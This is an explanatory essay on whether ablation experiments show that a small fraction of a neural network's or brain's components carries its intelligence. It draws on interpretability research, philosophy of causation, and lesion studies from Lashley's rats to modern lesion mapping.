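# Causal efficacy as a test of which parts of a neural network or brain matter for intelligence

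## The claim that a small part of a network carries its intelligence

The causal efficacy of a part of a neural network or brain is how much changing only that part changes what the whole system does. Researchers usually measure it by ablation, in which they set a component's contribution to zero or replace it with an uninformative value and see how behaviour changes. A component is anything they can alter separately, from a single parameter (a learned number in an artificial network, also called a weight) to a whole layer. In a brain it may be a neuron or a region. Many ablations do very little, and people have concluded from this that only a small fraction of the parameters or neurons carries intelligence.

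The claim seems to conflict with the common observation that bigger systems tend to be more capable. Scott Alexander collected evidence for this observation in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* Animals with more neurons in the cerebral cortex tend to be cleverer, people with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and AI models with more parameters do better on benchmarks. He found this hard to explain. Extra neurons might store extra facts, but the pattern puzzles in an IQ test require hardly any facts, and it is not obvious how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would help anyone solve one within a minute.

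Neuron counts and brain size are only loosely related to cognitive ability. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* calls the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex, the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity across vertebrates. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, consider neuron counts a noisy predictor and note that body size alone explains around 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals. Within species the evidence is mixed, with support for a link between brain size and cognitive ability in guppies bred for different brain sizes but not in laboratory mice. For humans, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and test scores in 18,426 UK Biobank participants,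 which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation in scores unexplained.

Size is also only loosely related to ability in language models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on what a character in a story wrongly believes, and each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 points more accuracy. But the most accurate model had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and score. In one of its tests, a newer model with 27 billion parameters scored 33 out of 40, while an older one with 35 billion scored 25.

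Experiments that remove parts of networks provide evidence against this. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports deleting about half of the parameters of several conventional networks without harming their performance. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a method for identifying the least useful neurons in six language models. Removing a quarter of the eligible neurons left the models with 91% to 98% of their original performance. Removing half left four of them with 83% to 88%, and the other two with 61% and 66%.

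The two bodies of evidence do not contradict each other. Comparing large and small trained models tests how the number of components available during learning matters, whereas ablation tests the effect of removing components afterwards. A single harmless ablation is consistent with two explanations. A large network may learn better because it has more ways to find a good solution, as a friend quoted by Alexander suggests, and may then have more components than it needs. Or it may spread each job across so many components that losing any one has no noticeable effect, even though nearly all of them contribute.

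### The argument in steps

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, trace the claim to research on making language models cheaper to run. Engineers can prune many parameters at little cost in performance, and this suggests that the computation is unevenly distributed. Written out, the argument goes:

1. A component contributes to a system's intelligence only if it makes a difference to what the system does.
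2. Experiments find that most components make little difference.
3. Therefore a small fraction of the components carries the intelligence.

Step 1 is a principle about what counts as a contribution. Ablation experiments cannot confirm it, because researchers already assume it when they treat a change in behaviour as the sign that a part matters. Step 2 is an empirical claim, which researchers test by removing components from networks. Neurologists have long tested the corresponding claim about brains in people with brain damage.

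Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because a thousand components that each make little difference may make a large difference together. Testing this requires removing them jointly. A more demanding test is to delete everything except the supposed core and see whether the ability remains. A third test uses training. If a small fraction of the network carries an ability, then updating only that fraction should improve the ability about as much as updating the whole network.

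The word "intelligence" in step 3 also needs justification. If removing a part ruins every answer, that part may have been doing the reasoning, or it may have been keeping the system running. To tell which, researchers look for removals that damage one ability and spare another. The proposal that models contain a "cognitive core", a small part that reasons while the rest stores facts, depends on reasoning and factual recall being separable in this way.

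Kervadec and colleagues tested the conclusion by measuring how much of a model's internal computation must remain to reproduce its full output. Across 13 language models, the required share was generally large.

### Necessary, sufficient, or deserving most of the credit

Saying that a few components "carry" an ability can mean three things. They may be necessary as a set, so that the ability disappears if they are removed together. They may be sufficient as a set, so that the ability remains if everything else is removed. Or they may deserve most of the credit when the system's performance is divided among all its components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines necessity and sufficiency in much the same way.

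The smallest set of parts whose removal breaks a system can be much smaller than the smallest set that is enough for full performance. For example, a toy system might have four parts, a reader that takes in quiz questions and three solvers that receive them from the reader. The quiz has 30 questions, ten each on arithmetic, spelling and geography, and each solver covers one subject. Removing the reader, a quarter of the system, reduces the score to zero, but keeping the score at 30 requires all four parts.

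A common rule for dividing credit among the parts is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is the average rise in score when a part is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the parts on one at a time. Under this rule, the reader gets 15 of the 30 points and each solver gets 5. The smallest group with more than half of the credit is the reader and one solver, which make up half of the system.

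If every solver covers all three subjects, removing the reader still lowers the score as much as before. But the reader and any one solver can now get a perfect score together, so the reader's credit rises to 22.5 points.

| | Each solver covers one subject | Every solver covers all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set whose removal brings the score to zero | Reader (1/4) | Reader (1/4) |
| Smallest set that keeps the full score on its own | All four parts (4/4) | Reader and any solver (2/4) |
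| Smallest set with more than half of the credit | Reader and any solver (2/4) | Reader (1/4) |
| Loss from removing one solver | 10 points | None |

In the second version, the reader cannot answer any questions itself. But removing any one solver makes no difference, so someone who removed them only one at a time might conclude that the reader does everything. Removing all three solvers at once would expose the mistake.

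Real networks contain both components that work in series, so that the later one depends on the earlier, and components that work in parallel as backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives examples of both from transformers, the design behind most language models. It is a guide to a related technique in which researchers replace a component's output with its output on another input. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) derives which components belong in the smallest set that reproduces or blocks an answer. The smallest set that reproduces an answer includes every component that works jointly with others, but only one from each group of backups. Researchers can block the answer by removing either one member of a joint group or a whole group of backups.

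It is easy to mistake evidence that a component is sufficient for a behaviour for evidence that it is necessary, and vice versa. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a typical case of the first mistake, in which an experiment shows that intervening on some components is enough to change a behaviour, and the write-up calls those components the mechanism behind it, although other routes might have produced the same change. The opposite mistake is just as common in discussions of intelligence. If disabling a handful of neurons breaks a model, the model needs those neurons, but this gives no reason to think that they could do anything by themselves.

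### The parts of a transformer

Barez and colleagues describe the standard structure of a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It represents each token in the text as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Its feed-forward block (often called an MLP) then works on each position separately. One matrix, W₁, expands the vector into a much longer list, a simple non-linear function acts on each number in that list, and a second matrix, W₂, brings the result back to the original length:

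output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the incoming vector, σ is the non-linear function, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. W₂, the down-projection matrix, appears often in work on small sets of components whose removal ruins a network's performance. A neuron is one channel that outputs a single number. Many researchers count only the channels in the long middle list, while others include the outputs of further matrices, so a figure like "0.1% of neurons" is hard to interpret without knowing which channels were counted.

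Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which is a set of smaller feed-forward blocks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Such a model uses only part of its parameters on any one token, though it may use different parts for different tokens.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do not overwrite the vector that they receive. They add to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

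h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It makes ablation easy to carry out, since setting a component's output to zero strikes one term from the sum. The effects do not stop there, because every later layer reads the altered sum and computes something different from it. A large drop in performance can therefore come from the missing term itself or from the disturbance that it causes further on.

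### What the scores measure

In all of this work, "intelligence" means scores on chosen tasks, usually IQ tests for people and mostly text prediction and benchmark questions for language models. Whether a component matters can depend on which score is used.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens))

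or, in words, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a text of two tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4: the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Suppose an ablation leaves the first prediction alone and cuts the second to 1/5,000. The product is now 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 100, although half of the predictions are as good as they were.

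*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) measures how much a layer matters by the rise in perplexity when it is removed, and reports that removing one of the first few layers of an 80-layer model pushes perplexity above 10,000. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) silenced seven neurons that they call critical in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.41 to 3.86 million. A model that spread its probability evenly over the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the Llama 3 models would have a perplexity of 128,000, so the result is about thirty times worse than even guessing. To do that badly, the model must have given the right tokens far less than an even share of the probability.

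Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is easier to grasp but has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is about 25% on a test with four options per question. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, with half of its experts removed. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the model scored between 26% and 29%, which is close to guessing. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, it still scored about 64%, well above guessing.

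Researchers often calculate the share of performance that a model "retains" by dividing its score after ablation by its score before. Correct guesses also distort this figure, because they count towards both scores. A model that drops from 50% to 25% on a four-option test has retained half its score, but it now does no better than random guessing.

The models that Qin and colleagues damaged scored exactly zero on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, where random guessing would have earned about 10%. The scoring accepted an answer only if it was phrased in a fixed way, so a zero means that the models had stopped phrasing their answers that way. We can't tell from the score whether they had also lost the knowledge the questions tested.

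## Deciding what it means for a part to matter

The claim that a small part of a network is responsible for its intelligence assumes that a component contributes only if it makes a difference. Philosophers of science have made this principle precise in the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known statement is James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X would change Y.

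An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives the example of a barometer, whose readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both. If someone turns the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, the weather stays the same, so the reading does not cause the storm. Giving patients a drug may not meet this definition of an intervention because of the placebo effect. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they expect to, in which case giving them the drug changes the outcome, but not through the drug's chemistry.

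Experiments on artificial networks come close to this ideal, because a researcher can set the output of one neuron to any value without changing anything except what the network computes from it. Strokes and surgery rarely affect one part of a brain without affecting others directly.

The size of an effect is the expected output under one setting minus the expected output under another:

effect = E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

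Here E is the expected value, "do" means that the experimenter sets X instead of just observing it, and B stands for the background circumstances. In a typical ablation, x is the value the component would normally take and x′ is zero. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly when intact and 64% with one neuron set to zero, the neuron's effect is 6 percentage points.

The background matters because the same component can have a large effect in one setting and none in another. In the quiz system with interchangeable solvers, for example, removing a solver lowers performance only if it is the last one left.

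An average can also hide changes on individual inputs. Suppose an ablation changes 20 of 100 answers, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The average effect on accuracy is zero. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* has a separate notation for the output a model would have given on a particular input if a component had taken a different value.

### Almost every component is a cause

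Woodward's definition is easy to meet, because a single intervention that changes the output is enough. Since the later layers of a transformer all read the residual stream, setting almost any neuron to zero will shift the output probabilities, even if only in the sixth decimal place. Setting it to an enormous value could ruin the output, even if the neuron normally has almost no effect. So a tester needs some criterion beyond being a cause to separate the few important components from the rest.

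Most ablation studies use the size of the effect. This is a reasonable start, but a component can affect the output by several routes at once, and the total may be misleading. Woodward's entry includes a pair of equations that show how:

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

U and V stand for all other influences. X affects Z directly, with strength b, and also through Y, with strength ac, so its total effect is b + ac per unit. If b is 2, a is 1 and c is −2, the total is zero. Someone who changed X would then see no change in Z, although each unit of X would change Z by 2 if Y were held fixed.

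Similarly, when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). The heads then look less important than they were. An experiment can also make a part look more important than it is, and the same paper gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disturbs the circuits downstream and disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song.

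The paper therefore treats whether behaviour depends on a component and what the component does as separate questions. An ablation can answer the first. To answer the second, researchers have to say which operation they think the component performs and then test predictions that would fail if it did something else.

### Causes and enabling conditions

A part can have a large, correctly measured effect even if it has little to do with the content of the answers. Similarly, taking away either the striking or the oxygen prevents a match from lighting, but people usually call the striking the cause and the oxygen an enabling condition.

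The difference is hard to define. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) words J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Striking a dry match in oxygen is sufficient for a flame but unnecessary, since a lighter would also have worked. The striking alone is not sufficient, but without it the remaining conditions would not produce a flame. The same is true of the oxygen, so Mackie's definition counts both as causes.

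*Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) reports that John Stuart Mill thought the choice between an event's causes depends on the interests of whoever is asking, and that most philosophers have agreed with him. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a chamber and a fire breaks out there, investigators will blame the leak that let the oxygen in. Franklin-Hall looks for a more principled answer in a trade-off between abstraction, which favours leaving out detail, and stability, which favours relationships that hold when circumstances change.

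For a network, a more practical test of whether a part matters is whether changing it can change which output the network produces. Pulling out a computer's power lead stops all output, so removing it has the largest possible total effect. But adjusting the power supply can't make the computer print one word instead of another, while pressing different keys can.

A similar case in cells involves RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which the cell then uses to build proteins. Weber explains in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* that tampering with the enzyme affects whether the cell makes a protein and how fast, but not the order of the protein's building blocks. Changing the DNA can produce any order. Ross argues, in a chapter on explanation in biology, that biologists choose which causes to cite partly by how much control each gives over the outcome.

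Here, an enabling condition is something that an ability needs to run but that does not determine its answers. Some of the parameters whose removal ruins a language model may be enabling conditions.

### Measuring how finely a part controls the output

Woodward calls fine control "specificity". A cause is specific if it has many possible settings and different settings lead to different outcomes. He also uses the word for a cause that affects one thing and little else. A cause can be specific in the first sense without being specific in the second. For example, a keyboard gives fine control over what a letter says, but it is just as necessary for writing emails and entering passwords. Ablations that damage one ability and spare another are evidence of the second kind of specificity.

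Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure fine control using information theory. The measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting values of the effect:

specificity = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / p(y)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the experimenter chooses setting x, and p(y) is the probability of output y averaged over those choices. The result measures, in bits, how much knowing the setting reduces our uncertainty about the output on average. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely outputs, and each further bit doubles the number of outputs we can distinguish.

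The experimenter has to choose the settings because ordinary mutual information can mislead when something else affects both variables (Simoes 2024). A barometer reading carries a lot of information about storms, but its specificity for them is zero, because changing the reading does not affect the weather. Simoes and two co-authors had earlier adapted the measure of Griffiths and colleagues to machine learning as "causal information gain".

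An experimenter has a computer with 32 keys, each of which prints a different character. With the power on, she presses every key equally often. Before we know which key she pressed, each character has a probability of 1/32. Once we know the key, the character is certain. The keyboard's specificity is therefore log₂(1 ÷ 1/32) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Now the experimenter holds down one key and flips the power switch, leaving it on half of the time. The output is either that character or a blank, each with probability 1/2, and the switch position determines which. The switch's specificity is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. Adding keys would raise the keyboard's specificity, but the specificity of a two-position switch can never exceed 1 bit.

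Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity has no definite value until someone says how probable each setting is. If the power is on 99% of the time, as it might be in an office, the switch's specificity falls to

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

while the keyboard's is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 bits. If the typist uses only two keys, equally often, the keyboard's specificity with the power on is just 1 bit.

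| | Power switch | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost after disabling it | All | All |
| Specificity with settings equally likely and the other part working | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Specificity with the power on 99% of the time | 0.08 bits | 4.95 bits |

An ablation cannot tell the switch and the keyboard apart, because disabling either one stops all output. Varying them does.

Probabilities are harder to choose for parameters than for neurons. A neuron's output changes with the text, so a researcher can use the values it takes on ordinary text. But a parameter keeps the same value for every input after training. If the researcher counts only that value, the parameter's specificity is zero, however much the model depends on it. To get a nonzero specificity, the researcher must choose a range of alternative values, and the result will depend on that range.

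High specificity does not prove intelligence either. The keyboard scores 5 bits without computing anything, and would still do so if someone rewired it so that each key printed a different wrong character. The measure is useful mainly for checking whether a part with a large effect on the output also affects its content.

Researchers can make this check without calculating any bits. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers a language model that answers a multiple-choice question after seeing a cue that names a wrong option, and asks whether the model's explanation of its answer depends on which option the cue named. Disrupting a site in the network might change the explanation simply because the model needs that site to write fluently. The paper therefore proposes replacing the model's internal representation of the cue with its representation of a different cue. The site passes only if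 the explanation shifts towards the new cue, and by more than it does after a matched change that carries no information about either cue.

### Whether a part belongs to the mechanism

Neuroscientists often want to know which parts make up the mechanism behind an ability. Carl Craver proposed a test for this in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, a component must be part of the system, and the component and system must be mutually manipulable, which means that intervening on the component changes what the system does, and intervening on what the system does changes the component.

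For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs a rat's ability to find its way, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. In a language model, ablation tests whether a component affects performance. To test whether the task affects the component, researchers can give the model arithmetic problems and record which components respond. A channel that has the same value whatever the task would fail this half of the test, even if removing it made the model's performance collapse.

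Critics object that Craver borrowed Woodward's notion of an intervention for a purpose it does not fit. Woodward's notion requires that an intervention on one thing affect another only through the first, but no one can change a whole while leaving all its parts alone. Getting a rat to navigate already includes getting its hippocampus to do something. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that, within Woodward's theory, the test implies either that no part belongs to a mechanism in Craver's sense or that belonging to one is a form of causation, which Craver denied. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, add that the ideal experiments in Craver's definition are impossible in principle. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects instead that mutual manipulability runs both ways,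 whereas explanation should run from the parts to the whole.

One reply is to accept interventions that change the part and the whole together, which philosophers call "fat-handed". *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses them to explain how the levels are related without either causing the other. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, instead treат the test as a guide to evidence. On their revised view, something is a component because it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) report that the revised theory is gaining acceptance in several fields. But Craver originally wanted a relation distinct from causation, and it is unclear whether a definition based on causal position can provide one.

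Much of this dispute is about definitions, and researchers can run both kinds of experiment without settling it. A bigger problem is that an enabling condition can pass both tests. Blood flow to a brain region rises when a person uses that region, and cutting off the blood stops the region from working, but few people would say that the blood vessels do the thinking. Mutual manipulability therefore has to be combined with something like specificity.

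### Efficacy and relevance

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used "causal efficacy" in a narrower sense in a series of papers from around 1990. Suppose that water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. For Jackson and Pettit, the efficacious property is the momentum of the particular molecules that break the glass. The water's temperature is not efficacious, but they count it as causally relevant because it makes it almost certain that some molecules or other will hit the glass hard enough to break it.

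They called an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen while the hardware does the physical work. We can learn from the temperature that the glass would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed, which a list of collisions leaves out.

Many properties belong to a network as a whole, as temperature belongs to a gas. Suppose two networks start from different random parameters and both learn to add. "Has learned to add" is true of each network and explains why it gets its sums right, although different parameters may produce the sums in each. A full list of the parameters with the largest effects in one network would not reveal what the two have in common. Size and redundancy are also properties of the whole, and may explain why a network learned well or why it survives damage,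 but no one can ablate size by setting a neuron to zero. Finding that a few components account for most of a network's performance on a task therefore does not refute an explanation that cites the network's size.

Jaegwon Kim objected that, on Jackson and Pettit's account, properties of this kind don't cause anything and only give us information about the things that do. Woodward's account avoids this problem because cooling the water is an intervention that changes whether the flask cracks, so the temperature is a cause in the same sense as anything else. Interpretability researchers have a related idea called causal abstraction. Barez and colleagues explain that a high-level description of a network is correct if intervening on the variables in the description has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Researchers can therefore test claims about larger patterns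 by experiment too.

Ablation studies use "causal efficacy" in a different sense from Jackson and Pettit, who were asking what actually produced an event. In ablation studies, it belongs to components instead of properties, comes in degrees, and depends on what would happen if the component were different. A component can be efficacious in Jackson and Pettit's sense but not in the ablation sense if it has a backup. For example, a quiz solver may produce the answers even though removing it would change nothing, because the backup would produce the same ones.

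A component can also have high causal efficacy in the ablation sense while adding nothing to the right answer. For example, an attention head might only suppress a wrong answer that another component keeps promoting, and removing the head would change the output. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the head prevents something that would have prevented the right answer. Woodward notes in his entry that interventionists count such cases as causation, while theories that require a continuous physical process from cause to effect do not. Ablation studies count them too, so a list of the components with the largest effects may include some that only keep others from interfering.

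## What brain lesions show about the parts needed for intelligence

Psychologists studied brain lesions to find out whether intelligence depends on a small part of the brain, long before anyone could ask the same question about an artificial network. A lesion is a limited area of damage. Experimenters can make lesions in animals, but in people they have to rely on those left by strokes, tumours, surgery and head wounds. The best-known early results suggested that no small part of the brain was especially important for intelligence.

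### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley searched for the part of the brain that stores a memory. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment in which 19 rats learned the way out of a maze. Lashley then damaged between 14% and 50% of each rat's cortex and tested whether the rat still knew the route. If one region held the memory, only the rats that had lost that region should have forgotten the maze. Lashley found no such region and concluded that the whole brain takes part in storing the memory.

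Lashley drew two principles from work of this kind. The first, mass action, is that performance falls in proportion to how much cortex is missing, wherever the damage is. The second, equipotentiality, is that any intact part of the relevant tissue can take over from the missing parts. If both are true, no single small part of the cortex is responsible for the ability. Mass action differs from simple backups, as in the quiz system with interchangeable solvers, because every loss of cortex lowers performance.

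According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley speculated that someone could slice off the cortex, rotate it 180 degrees and let the cut fibres rejoin at random, with very little effect on behaviour. Roger Sperry, who worked under him for five years, thought that the specific connections between neurons were essential.

Later critics objected that maze learning may look distributed across the cortex even if every part is specialised, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If a cortex had four equal areas, one for each of these senses, and a maze had 20 turns, with five depending on each sense, then removing any one area would cause five errors and removing any two would cause ten. The number of errors would depend only on how much cortex was missing, as Lashley's principles predict, even though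 no area could do another's job. A task that needed only sight would reveal the specialisation, because only removing the visual area would cause errors.

In notes quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, Lashley called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" and wrote that psychologists were hardly closer to analysing it than to analysing how people learn calculus. A complex task is a poor test of whether parts of the brain are interchangeable, because damage almost anywhere can make the task harder.

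The Chinese psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half of the cortex from infant rats, in four different ways, and later trained them on a maze. In 1937 he reached a compromise view, that each part of the cortex has its own local function and also helps the other parts work (*Looking at nerves, seeing the mind*). His results also supported the view that damage in infancy does far less harm than damage in adulthood.

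### People born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain under the cerebrum, has most of the brain's neurons. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) estimated that it contains about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, or 80%. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, put the number at over 50 billion, more than twice as many as in the cerebral cortex. A few people are born without a cerebellum and survive, and according to a popular story, some of them move and think normally. If that were true, most of the neurons in a human brain would be unnecessary for intelligence.

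Fiez and Stoodley call the story a "neuromyth". In every well-studied case, they found evidence of motor and cognitive problems. People with the condition learned to walk late and spoke indistinctly. Their language was also delayed, they did poorly in school, and some reports described them as having low intelligence.

The evidence is thin, though. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (2022) notes that many people with the condition die early, that the data on survivors are few and inconsistent, and that small remnants of the cerebellum usually remain. Those who survive long enough to be tested may be unusually mild cases. But the condition can result from a gene mutation, premature birth or bleeding around birth, any of which may harm other parts of the brain, so the missing cerebellum may not cause all of the survivors' difficulties.

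Even so, these cases are good evidence against estimating intelligence from the total number of neurons. Someone with a small fraction of the usual number can learn to walk and talk, which would be very surprising if every neuron contributed equally. The cerebellum is also built differently from the cerebral cortex. Its cortex has three layers instead of six, and its output comes from Purkinje cells, a type of neuron found nowhere else. We therefore have no reason to expect a neuron in the cerebellum to contribute the same amount as one in the cerebral cortex.

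The cerebellum may still contribute to intelligence. A brain that grows up without one has years to develop other ways of doing things, so such cases are weak evidence about what would happen if an adult suddenly lost theirs. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is training a model without some component from the start.

Early damage to the cerebellum may be more harmful than later damage, the opposite of what Tsang's rats suggest about the cortex. Fiez and Stoodley report that injuries to the cerebellum during development often leave lasting cognitive problems, while the evidence for specific problems after injuries in adults is mixed. They suggest that the cerebellum helps the cortex learn by predicting what will happen next and correcting errors. If they are right, a part of the brain can matter much more for acquiring an ability than for using it later, and studying lesions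 only in adults would lead researchers to underestimate its importance.

Standard tests may also miss some of the damage. Adults with cerebellar damage can still move, but their movements are badly timed, and Fiez and Stoodley describe similar timing problems in speech and sentence processing. Many still score in the normal range on tests that psychologists designed with the cerebrum in mind.

### Mapping intelligence in people with brain damage

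Most modern lesion studies examine adults with damage to the cerebrum. They usually measure either general intelligence or fluid intelligence. General intelligence, or g, is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

The standard method divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, researchers compare the scores of patients whose lesions include it with those of patients whose lesions do not. This requires thousands of comparisons, so they adjust the threshold for statistical significance to limit false positives. They also leave out voxels damaged in too few patients. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, included only voxels damaged in at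 least four patients.

Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, applied this method to 241 patients. Lower g was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect regions. Bownds (2010), in *Lesion mapping of our brain's general intelligence system*, reports that one region at the front of the left hemisphere was linked to g but not to any individual subtest. Ralph Adolphs, a co-author of the 2010 lesion study, pointed out in a Caltech press release that intelligence could have turned out to depend on how the whole brain functions and not on specific areas, which was close to Lashley's view.

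Barbey and colleagues found a similar network, mainly on the left, in 182 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. Their study could not have detected a role for deep brain structures, because their map did not cover them.

One proposal is that intelligence depends on the "multiple-demand" system, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), by Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues, examined 80 patients and found that damage to these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not. Patients with more damage to the system had a greater loss, so something like mass action may hold within a limited network even if it fails for the brain as a whole.

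*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, used scores on 23 tests from 473 patients. It linked g to an area of the left hemisphere where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to the white matter on that side. The left hemisphere may stand out partly because almost every test required some language, though about half were mainly visual.

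Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, came to a different conclusion. They gave 12 visual puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. The healthy group solved 8.67 on average, patients with frontal lesions solved 7.07, and patients with lesions elsewhere solved 8.07, which was not significantly below the healthy group. Patients with right frontal damage had the lowest average, 6.49.

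| Study | Patients | Measure | Where damage went with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | 241 | g | Frontal and parietal network, white matter |
| Barbey and colleagues | 182 | g | Mainly left frontal and parietal areas, white matter |
| *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* | 80 | Fluid intelligence | Multiple-demand regions |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | Fluid intelligence | Frontal lobes, especially the right |
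| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | g | Left temporal, parietal and occipital junction, white matter |

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tests, because batteries that measure g include vocabulary and general knowledge, while Raven's puzzles use only shapes. The studies in the table are also not fully independent, because Gläscher and colleagues and Sozer and colleagues both drew their patients from a registry at the University of Iowa.

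Cipolotti and colleagues also reported that damage to the multiple-demand system made no difference to scores, which seems to contradict the 2010 result. But only 23 of the patients they compared had no damage to the system. They also measured damage as the share of each lesion that fell inside the system, instead of the amount of the system that was destroyed. On that measure, a 2 cubic centimetre lesion entirely inside the system counts as 100%, while a 40 cubic centimetre lesion half inside it counts as 50%, although it has destroyed ten times as much of the system. When they analysed the system's regions separately, damage to one region on the right side did predict lower scores.

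The role of white matter complicates the claim that a small fraction of neurons carries intelligence. White matter consists mostly of fibres connecting neurons in different places, so cutting it may lower g by disconnecting intact regions. Gläscher and colleagues suggest that general intelligence draws on connections between regions that handle language, space, working memory and planning. The fibres could be an enabling condition for intelligence because they link these regions.

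The effects are also modest. Patients with frontal lesions in the study by Cipolotti and colleagues still solved about four fifths as many puzzles as healthy people, whereas a language model's performance collapsed when Qin and colleagues silenced seven of its neurons. One reason may be that people with the most disabling damage never enter these studies. Cipolotti and colleagues excluded anyone with serious problems of perception or language, and a patient in a coma can't take a test. The maps therefore show which damage lowers the scores of people who can still do the tests, and leave out many of the parts that a person needs to think.

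### Double dissociation

If damage to one brain region makes people worse at puzzles but not at naming objects, the region may be specialised for puzzles. Or puzzles may simply be harder, so that almost any damage would affect them first. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by finding another region where damage impairs naming but spares puzzles. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is evidence that the two abilities depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

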